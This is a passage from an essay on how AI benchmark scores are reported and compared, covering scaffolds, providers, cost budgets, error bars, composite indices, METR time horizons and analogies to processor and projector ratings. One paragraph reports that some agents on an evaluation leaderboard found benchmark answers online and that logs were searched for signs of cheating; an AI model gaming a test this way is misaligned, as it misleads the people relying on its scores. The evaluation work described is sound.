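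Developers of the strongest models no longer report scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, because both are saturated, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* observes that Indian models have their best results on these two tests. When each group reports the tests that suit it, buyers can't compare a smaller developer's model with a leading one, even if nobody intended this.

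A developer can make its choice of tests easier to trust by stating the rule it used. *InfiX-V1* (2026) scored 44 candidate tests on how many of 24 other model reports used them, how noisy and reliable their results were, and how closely they duplicated other tests. It kept 23, and dropped MMLU and HumanEval in favour of cleaner variants. None of the criteria favours tests on which InfiX-V1 scores highly. Publishing the rule before testing would have made it even more convincing, because the developer measured the noise on successive versions of the model in training and so had already seen some results.

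Outsiders are much less likely to detect a choice among runs or private versions. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 entries only because the entries appeared on a public website, where anyone could collect the contests. When a company tests 27 versions on its own computers, only its internal records show how many it tried and what the unpublished ones scored.

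## Testing every model under the same conditions

A standard test would take many of these choices away from the developer. Under the ANSI procedure, every projector displays a full white screen and every tester sets the contrast by the same rule, though the control's position can differ from one projector to the next.

An AI test can use both methods. The tester can fix the questions, prompt, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and budget. Other settings, such as temperature, may have no single value that suits every model. Developers recommend different temperatures for their models, and a tester who follows each recommendation applies the same rule to every model.

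### Common set-ups in use

The early template for this kind of testing was HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2022. Before then, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. The researchers raised this to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions.

HELM mostly tested models that read a question and wrote an answer. Tests of agents also need a common scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They found that earlier evaluators had run four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks.

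Their software accepts any scaffold that a researcher can wrap in a short Python function that takes the tasks and returns the answers. It spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, records every call to the model and calculates the cost from the price per token. Another language model then searches the records for signs that an agent cheated or the test broke. The project took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

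The search turned up faults that would not have been visible in the scores alone. Some agents had found a benchmark's answers online. One scaffold, supplied with TAU-bench, an airline customer-service test, had real test questions among its worked examples, and Kapoor and colleagues threw out its results. A leak like that affects every model that uses the scaffold, so identical conditions do not guarantee a meaningful score.

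Epoch AI runs its own tests in Inspect, a software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, with consistent, documented settings for every model. It reports a score only after clearing all technical errors, except in extreme cases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, also fixes a budget. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of a Chinese open-weight model. For most agent tasks, CAISI used Inspect's ReAct scaffold, in which the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It allowed 500,000 "weighted tokens" on SWE-bench Verified and a million on two other tests, presumably for each task:

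weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually much larger than unique input, because an agent's scaffold resends the model's earlier work at each step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique tokens, or 10 million counting repeats. It has used 392,000 weighted tokens, made up of 100,000 for output, 92,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input. The weights roughly follow what developers charge. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges 17% of the output price for new input and 1.7% for repeated input.

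CAISI followed the recommendations of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, for temperature, reasoning and several other settings. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test to check its set-up. CAISI also used Z.ai's prompt on its mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. On one of these tests, GLM-5.2 came second of five models with 97.8%. A 5% drop would have put it last if the other scores had stayed the same.

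CAISI also chooses its benchmarks before it sees the results. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American ones, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI and DeepSeek used different sets of benchmarks, so the test conditions can't explain the whole gap. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond.

### When only the scaffold or the provider changes

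The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the scores from Epoch AI's scaffold comparison. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both scored between about 55% and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and changing the scaffold shifted each model's score across much of that range.

A model's score can also differ between two products from the same developer. Snorkel AI, a company that supports and hosts benchmarks, lists results for MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in Codex but only 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, also passed 7.9%. Astra's score is either twice Fable's or equal to it, depending on which OpenAI product the tester uses. The percentages correspond to 16 and 8 tasks, so chance could account for part of the difference.

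The provider, the company whose servers run the model, can change a score without the tester noticing. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, returned empty answers or cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. If a model that normally gets 80% right lost 10 of its 198 answers to errors, its score would fall by about four points.

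In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon's service, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone testing only on Amazon might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers changed the version of a model without notice and kept the same name.

CAISI avoids these problems with open-weight models by running them on its own servers, but it has to use cloud services to reach closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

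### Is a common scaffold neutral?

The main objection to a fixed set-up is that it suits some models better than others. Developers train their models to use particular tools, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. A full white field likewise suited LCD and DLP projectors better than CRT projectors.

Good evidence supports this objection. Kapoor and colleagues tested models on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, in two scaffolds called BrowserUse and SeeAct. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct. A tester who picked either as the common scaffold would have favoured one company, even if unintentionally.

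On the same leaderboard, a benchmark later went from unsolved to solved within about a week, with no change to the model. The benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the leaderboard's team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed that the model did much better in Claude Code. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists the model's score on the hard version as 77.78%, and the page for *CORE-Bench Hard* describes the benchmark as solved after the team also corrected some grading errors.

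However, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such advantage. METR, a research group, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither appeared to do better than in METR's own default scaffolds. One of those was a simple ReAct loop, and the other was slightly more elaborate, with an adviser that suggests a strategy before each action.

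Opus 4.5 appears in both cases, so a general inability to use unfamiliar tools can't explain the CORE-Bench result. More likely, CORE-Agent was a poor scaffold for this model. Researchers had written it in 2024 for much weaker models, with prompts specific to CORE-Bench. METR's tasks were different, which may also have mattered. But the trial in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* likewise found only small differences between three scaffolds, so a good common scaffold probably lowers a recent model's score by a few points at most, while an outdated one can lower it far more.

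Kapoor and colleagues found that a general-purpose scaffold usually scored below one written for the benchmark, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. An equal loss for every model would leave the ranking unchanged, but the loss is unlikely to be equal, since Epoch AI reports that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. A bare scaffold may therefore rank the models correctly but exaggerate the gap between the best models and the rest.

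Letting each developer bring its own scaffold would not make the test neutral either. As the MBABench result shows, the tester would still have to decide which of a developer's products to use. Developers would also have a reason to tune their scaffolds to the benchmark. Epoch AI raises this risk about customising the scaffold for each model. Some models would also get more chances than others. The leaderboard's page for CORE-Agent lists 24 models from several companies, but its page for Claude Code lists only four, all from Anthropic.

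In one respect, the objection is stronger for AI than it was for projectors. A CRT projector is dim when the whole screen is white, and its owner can't change that, but a buyer whose model performs badly in CORE-Agent can run it in Claude Code instead. The best answer is probably to test each model in both a well-maintained common scaffold and its developer's main product. If two models finish in the same order both times, the choice of scaffold doesn't matter much to the comparison, but if the order changes, buyers need to know both results.

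### Equal budgets instead of equal settings

Giving every model the same settings can be hard, because the same label could mean quite different amounts of work for different models. Kapoor and colleagues tested some models at "high" reasoning effort. For Anthropic's models this meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the default in the software they used, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens its settings allow. In 21 of 36 comparisons, higher reasoning effort gave an equal or lower score, perhaps partly because 4,096 tokens is a small allowance for a long task.

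*Introducing FrontierCode* takes a middle course. Cognition, which made the benchmark, runs each model five times at every available effort level, averages the five results and reports the level with the highest average. This finds a suitable setting for each model, but one model's best setting may cost many times more than another's.

The tester could instead give each model the same amount of money. In a made-up example, two models attempt 100 tasks whose answers a program can check, so the buyer can keep trying until an answer passes or the money runs out. Model A costs $1 an attempt. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 60 of the tasks, and the model can't solve the other 40. Model B costs $4 an attempt, has a 65% chance per attempt on 80 of the tasks and can't solve the other 20.

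| Limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 0% |
| $4 | 56% | 52% |
| $8 | 60% | 70% |
| $16 | 60% | 79% |

With one attempt each, B wins by 52% to 30%. With $4 each, A wins because $4 buys four attempts from A but only one from B. With $8 each, B leads again because A has already solved nearly everything it can. A buyer should look at the row closest to what they would spend, since none of these results is the true ranking.

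A buyer can also combine the models. Giving half the tasks to A with a limit of $4 per task and half to B with a limit of $8 would solve about 63%, with an average limit of $6. With a $6 limit on every task, A alone would solve 59% and B alone 52%. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such mixtures when they draw a "Pareto frontier", the line of best scores available at each cost. The most expensive model they ran was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On a test of scientific data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

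A recent leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI gives a milder, real example. Its benchmark uses 196 checkpoints to measure how code quality declines as an agent keeps working on a program. By one of its measures, GPT-6 Astra cleared 62 checkpoints at Xhigh effort, at $3.87 per checkpoint, and 57 at Medium, at $1.33. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 58 at Medium, at $0.99. Astra leads if the buyer will pay for Xhigh. At Medium, it costs about a third more than Opus and clears one fewer checkpoint, a difference too small to rank them.

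Prices change, however, so a ranking by cost can soon go out of date. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Counting tokens avoids this problem but gives a token from a small, cheap model the same weight as one from a large, expensive model. Claude Opus 4.1 was on Kapoor and colleagues' frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. If testers publish the token counts, anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

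Testers must also decide whether to count the cost of failed tasks. When CAISI compared the costs of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, it counted only the tasks that both models solved. This stops a model from looking cheap because it gave up early on hard tasks, but it leaves out the cost of failures, which buyers also pay. Depending on the benchmark, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so no single conversion factor could make the two models' budgets equal.

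### Base and peak results for computer processors

Computer makers had a similar dispute over test conditions and settled it by allowing two results. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit body whose members include competing manufacturers. In May, it released the latest version of its processor test, SPEC CPU 2026, which has 52 programs in four groups called suites (SPEC, 2026).

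SPEC distributes the programs as source code, so the tester has to compile them into runnable software. Compilers have many optional settings, called flags, that affect how fast the program runs. A tester could use none of them or spend weeks finding the best combination for each program. SPEC acknowledges that any single point in this range might seem arbitrary, so it allows two levels of tuning.

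For a "base" result, SPEC requires the tester to use the same compiler and flags for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, with a few technical exceptions. For a "peak" result, the tester may choose different flags for each program. The tester may also run a program on practice data, see which parts take longest and recompile it using that information, which the base rules forbid.

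Peak results are optional, but anyone who publishes one on SPEC's website must also publish the base result. Anyone who publishes one elsewhere must supply the base result on request. Both types of result must come from products that ordinary customers can get now or within three months. SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", which are optimisations tuned so narrowly to its programs that they could not reasonably be expected to help real software.

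The base rule requires each competitor to use the same flags for every program, but different competitors can use different compilers and flags. A base result therefore measures a processor, its memory and its compiler together, much as a test of Astra in Codex measures both the model and the product.

### MLPerf's closed and open divisions

MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers run AI models. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes a closed division, in which every company must use the same model as the reference version, and an open division, in which a company may retrain the model or use a different one. AIwire (2025) adds that the specifications also fix the input data, its preparation and the required accuracy. Holding the model constant lets MLPerf compare machines. An AI benchmark compares models, so it holds the test conditions constant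 instead.

A company can enter the open division without entering the closed one. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that the chipmaker AMD did this with a text-to-video model, which limits comparison with its rivals. Without a closed result, readers can't tell how much the open division's extra freedom helped. SPEC prevents this problem by requiring a base result for the same system.

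MLPerf has the stricter rule on publicity. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that compares results from different divisions to say so in the main text, table or chart. The company must also identify every way in which the open-division result would not qualify for the closed division. A similar rule would have barred OpenAI from disclosing the difference between the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds only in a footnote.

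### A base-and-peak rule for AI scores

An AI version of SPEC's rule could require each developer to choose one scaffold, one general prompt and one effort setting for its whole table of results, and make one attempt at each task. These results would be the base scores. The developer could also report a peak score for any benchmark, using more attempts or different settings, as long as it described them and customers could use them too.

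This would change some of the launch tables described earlier. xAI would have had to print Grok 3's single-attempt score beside its majority-vote score, and readers would have seen that o3-mini had the higher single-attempt score. Anthropic did print both scores for Claude Opus 4, but the higher one would not have qualified because it depended on an internal scoring model. OpenAI could report the maximum at any effort level only as a peak score.

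However, the rule would do little about differences between scaffolds. If OpenAI used its memory features and Max effort for every benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 would be a legitimate base score. The rule would lower the published score by 1.3 points but leave it 36 points above the model's best result in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The higher score is the right one for a buyer choosing between products, since customers already have these features. A researcher who wants to compare the models themselves still needs scores from a common scaffold, which someone other than the developer would have to choose. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an internet forum, suggests that an outside auditor run both a company's own set-up and a standard one at launch, and report both scores.

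An AI version of SPEC's rule should leave out the exception that lets companies publish an estimated peak result without an estimated base result, as long as they label it as an estimate. With that exception, an early peak score could appear alone on launch day, when most people are paying attention, and the base score might arrive only after they had stopped looking.

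## Averaging over runs, questions and tasks

Under a base-and-peak rule, a developer would still report one attempt at each task, and the score would vary slightly with the choice of tasks and from run to run. The usual remedy is to average more results. An ANSI tester averages nine light readings, but it is less obvious what an AI tester should average.

Rerunning the same questions is like taking several light meter readings at one spot on the screen. Adding questions is like measuring more spots, so the nine points correspond most closely to the questions in one benchmark. Averaging scores across several benchmarks has no counterpart in the ANSI procedure and is more like averaging a projector's brightness, contrast and fan noise.

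### Why more runs can't replace more questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions it could have included. The model has some chance, x, of answering a particular question correctly. Its score depends partly on luck, because the sample may contain unusually easy or hard questions, and because the model may answer more or fewer of them correctly than these chances would predict.

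A single attempt at a question differs from x by a random error with variance σ². Averaging K independent attempts cuts that variance to σ²/K. But x itself varies from question to question, so the averaged score on a randomly chosen question has a variance of Var(x) plus the mean of σ²/K. Averaging over n independent questions divides the whole sum by n:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + mean σ² ÷ K) ÷ n

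The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true average about 95% of the time.

More questions shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only one. In Miller's example, the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12. For questions marked right or wrong, σ² is x(1 − x), with a mean of 1/6. Applied to a test the size of GPQA-Diamond, with its 198 questions, the formula gives these standard errors:

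| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 3.6 points |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | 2.2 points |
| 198 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.1 points |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 | 1.1 points |

Ten runs of the short test require as many answers as one run of the long test but give twice the standard error. An eleventh run would barely reduce that error.

Repeated runs can help less on real tasks than in Miller's example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chances of success on the mixed third were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of tasks would account for 78% of the variance. METR's six runs per task would then reduce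 the standard error by about 10% compared with a single run, and unlimited runs by only 12%.

Repeated runs are still useful. They usually take less work than writing new questions, and they show which tasks a model solves only sometimes. They also help a great deal if the tester cares only about the particular questions in the test, for instance when checking whether an update broke anything, because Var(x) then drops out of the calculation.

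Setting the temperature to zero makes the model give nearly the same answer every time, but Miller advises against using this to remove the random errors. On a true-or-false test with evenly spread chances of a correct answer, the model would always give its more likely answer, so every x would become 0 or 1 and Var(x) would rise from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run would stay the same, and further runs would no longer reduce it. The score can also change. If the chances run evenly from one third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75% without any change in the model's knowledge.

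### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems each translated into ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in Swahili too, so ten translations of one problem provide less information than ten separate problems. Similarly, nine brightness readings from one corner of a projector's image provide less information than nine spread across it.

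Miller corrects for this by adding a term for related questions:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ÷ n²

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions, i and j, in the same group. If the model tends to pass or fail related questions together, most of the products are positive and the variance grows. If the results within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

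With Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so DROP's questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Meta published confidence intervals with its Llama 3 models, which few developers did at the time, but Miller concluded that those for the reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta had ignored the grouping.

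### Comparing two models on the same questions

Buyers mostly want to know which of two models is better, and for this the tester can often use a smaller error margin. Two models tend to find the same questions hard. If both take the same test, an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them:

variance of the gap = (Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) ÷ n

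The covariance, Cov, is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions.

Suppose model A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 670. Someone who knows only these totals has to treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the gap is then 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points, so B could be the better model. Now suppose the records show that both models were right on 600 questions and both wrong on 230, while A alone was right on 100 and B alone on 70. The 830 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap. The standard error falls to 1.3 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5, so A is probably better.

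Miller therefore recommends publishing the gap, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores, as well as the number of questions in each test. A reader who has only the totals in a launch table has to use the wider interval.

Few researchers have followed this kind of advice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Skipping these tests is harmless when one model leads by 30 points on 1,000 questions, but it matters for leads of two or three points, which decide many rankings.

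### Scores that share no unit

An ANSI tester multiplies each of nine lux readings by a ninth of the picture's area to estimate the lumens landing on that part of the screen. Adding the nine estimates gives the total light, a physical quantity that exists whether or not anyone measures it. The nine rectangles have equal areas, so they get equal weight, and nobody has to judge how much each one matters.

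The sum of a coding score of 80% and a biology score of 50% doesn't measure anything. Although both are percentages, each counts questions of whatever difficulty the test's writers chose. The comparison with projectors is weakest here, because someone has to choose how to weight the tasks, and a different choice can change which model ranks first.

In this made-up example, two models take three tests:

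| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 60% |
| Biology | 50% | 75% |
| Law | 60% | 63% |
| Average, equal weights | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Average, coding counts half | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Coding counts half, harder biology test | 59.2 | 60.3 |

B leads with equal weights, and A leads if coding counts for half and the other two tests for a quarter each. In the last row, 40 of the biology test's 100 questions have been removed as too easy because both models got them right. A's biology score drops to 10 out of 60 and B's to 35 out of 60. The gap in biology widens from 25 percentage points to 42, which puts B ahead again, although the models' answers and the weights are the same as in the row above. At any given weight, a test has more influence on the comparison of averages if it spreads the models further apart.

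A model that leads on every test also has the highest weighted average under any set of positive weights. If each of two models leads on at least one test, the choice of weights can put either one ahead.

### Indices from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by judgement and publishes them. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine tests and gives a quarter of the total each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The weights have changed a good deal within the year. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% to GDPval-AA and 6% to GPQA, and neither is in the current index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a smaller update, replacing the models that grade the answers and one version of a test. This slightly raised scores, although the models being graded hadn't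 changed. Claude Opus 5 then ranked first with 63, a score that readers shouldn't compare with one from version 5.

Even converting one test's results to a common scale involves a choice. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produces an Elo rating, much like Chatbot Arena's. The index subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. On FrontierCode 2.0, which has the same weight, a model would have to solve about seven more of the 132 tasks to gain as much. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead on AA-Briefcase would add 1.5 points.

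The index also has random error. Artificial Analysis repeats its smaller tests, running the 40 problems from CritPt, a physics test, five times and the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. If the chances of success are spread as in Miller's example, the standard errors are still about 5.4 points for CritPt and 4.6 for Terminal-Bench. The same rough calculation for every test except AA-Briefcase, combined by weight, gives a standard error of about 1.1 index points. If two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them would have a similar standard error. A one-point lead on the index is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, even for someone who accepts the weights.

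For a particular buyer, it is better to base the weights on the buyer's own mix of tasks. If 60% of a company's tasks are coding and 40% are biology, an average with those weights estimates the share of its tasks that the model would complete. This average has a unit, and the buyer's workload plays the role that screen area plays for a projector. The method works only if the test questions resemble the company's tasks and each task matters equally. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* moves in this direction with separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, which weight each ability by how often it comes up in that field's work.

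Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index by fitting a statistical model instead of choosing weights. The statistical model gives each AI model a single level of ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly it rises. Epoch AI estimates all these quantities together from the scores of AI models that took some of the same tests. An AI model needs only four benchmark results to be included.

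This method deals well with the harder biology test in the example, because removing the 40 easy questions should raise the test's estimated difficulty and leave the two models' ratings roughly unchanged. But it assumes that one ability explains most of the results, so a model that is excellent in a narrow field can get a low rating. The choice of benchmarks still matters too, since a collection with many coding tests will favour models that are good at coding.

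The scale has no natural unit either. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, at about 142, and lists beside that rating scores of 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. A buyer can use the rating to place the model between two others, but can learn little from it alone about whether the model can do a given job. To its credit, Epoch AI gives lower and upper confidence bounds for each rating in its data.

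### METR's time horizon

METR's summary figure is easier to picture because it is in hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It is not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

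chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, and model B has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1. A has the longer horizon at 50%, but B has the longer one at 80%, at two hours compared with 71 minutes. A's two figures differ tenfold, more than the peak and ANSI ratings of any projector described earlier. METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons, and both are legitimate. The 50% figure suits someone who can check the work and throw away failures, while someone who has to rely on the result should look at the 80% figure or a stricter one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could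 distort the result.

The horizon is a point on a fitted curve, so unlike an average, it can fall when results improve. Raising one of the nine lux readings always raises the ANSI rating. But when METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect, nearly doubling to over two hours.

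The shortage of questions is serious here too. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Leaving out the roughly 34 public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public research tasks. METR calculates its error margins by repeatedly resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This accounts for grouping much as Miller's correction does. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a very wide 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

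METR has since added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

The rate at which horizons double is probably more reliable than any single horizon. According to Cotra, they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate.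 The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

METR's figure has a familiar unit, but it also has the limitation that equal ratios on its scale don't always mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

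### Reporting the best and worst parts

ANSI testers report how far the brightest and dimmest zones lie from the average. On the AmPro 7400, every zone was within 8% of the average. The case for reporting these deviations is stronger for AI models, because their abilities are much less even than the light from a decent projector.

In METR's recent tests, models that are strong at programming tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for this unevenness is that developers can more easily train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers.

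The pattern also appears within technical work. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. However, it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. These observations come from a small number of tasks, but they agree with the later results.

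The gap may be very large in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam had to convert Epoch AI's ratings into time horizons. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and closer to what a newcomer could do without background knowledge, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

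Copying the uniformity rule directly would cause a problem, however, because scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, whereas lux readings from different parts of a screen are. Raschka, who collects index results, lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on the Artificial Analysis index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. We can't tell from these scores whether the model is bad at science or the science tests are harder. A developer could solve this by giving a well-known model's scores beside its own. Epoch AI's ratings for separate fields do something similar by sharing the scale of the general index, so a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model rated 160 overall.

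A single benchmark's average can also hide uneven performance. GPT-5 solved roughly half of METR's two-hour tasks, but it solved a third of them every time. Another model could get the same average with a 50% chance of solving each task. A buyer who knows which tasks GPT-5 always solves can give it those with little checking, while the other model's work would always need checking. Any developer that has made repeated runs can report how many tasks its model always, sometimes or never solved. Artificial Analysis already scores one of its tests, AA-AnalystAgent, by pass^5, which credits a task only if all five attempts succeed.

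The extremes need error margins even more than the average does. If a model were equally good at nine subjects and each score had a standard error of 4 points, its best and worst scores would still differ by about 12 points on average. Tests with fewer questions have larger errors, so without those margins, a model's apparent worst subject may just be the one with the fewest questions.

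## How a standardised figure is inflated in its turn

Common conditions and larger averages make a score harder to manipulate. But they also let manufacturers know the test in advance and build products that do better on it without doing better anywhere else. Some projector makers did this with the ANSI procedure without breaking its rules.

### The white segment

Many DLP projectors have a single chip of mirrors and a spinning wheel of coloured filters. The chip displays the red, green and blue parts of the picture in turn, too quickly for the eye to separate them. Each filter wastes a lot of light because it blocks every colour but its own. A manufacturer can brighten the white parts of the picture by adding a clear segment to the wheel, which lets all the lamp's light through.

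Suppose the lamp sends 3,000 lumens to the colour wheel and each filter passes a third of them. With three equal segments, each colour is shown for a third of the time, so the projector produces 333 lumens of each, or 1,000 lumens of white. If the manufacturer adds a clear segment of the same size, each colour is shown for only a quarter of the time, and the three together produce 750 lumens. The clear segment adds another 750, for a total of 1,500. The ANSI rating has risen by half, while a pure red or blue is a quarter dimmer than before.

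The colours also look dimmer than the meter indicates. Kelley and colleagues explain that the eye adapts to the prevailing light, so a very bright white makes the colours around it look darker. They chose to measure only the light itself, which avoids arguments about perception.

The ANSI procedure relied on white being the sum of red, green and blue. That assumption was safe when the committee wrote the procedure, because projectors with a separate source of white were rare. By 2009 the assumption was no longer safe, as Kelley and colleagues found when they measured five projectors at NIST. The table gives the outputs in lumens.

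| Projector | Extra white? | White output | Colour output | White ÷ colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1,471 | 464 | 3.2 |
| B | No | 1,063 | 1,067 | 1.0 |
| C | Yes | 1,894 | 578 | 3.3 |
| D | Yes | 1,937 | 588 | 3.3 |
| E | No | 2,027 | 2,060 | 1.0 |

Projector B ranks last in white output and second in colour output. D is 82% brighter than B on a white screen, but B is 81% brighter than D in colour. The measurements have an uncertainty of about 6%, so the differences between white and colour output for B and for E are too small to be meaningful, as is D's lead over C.

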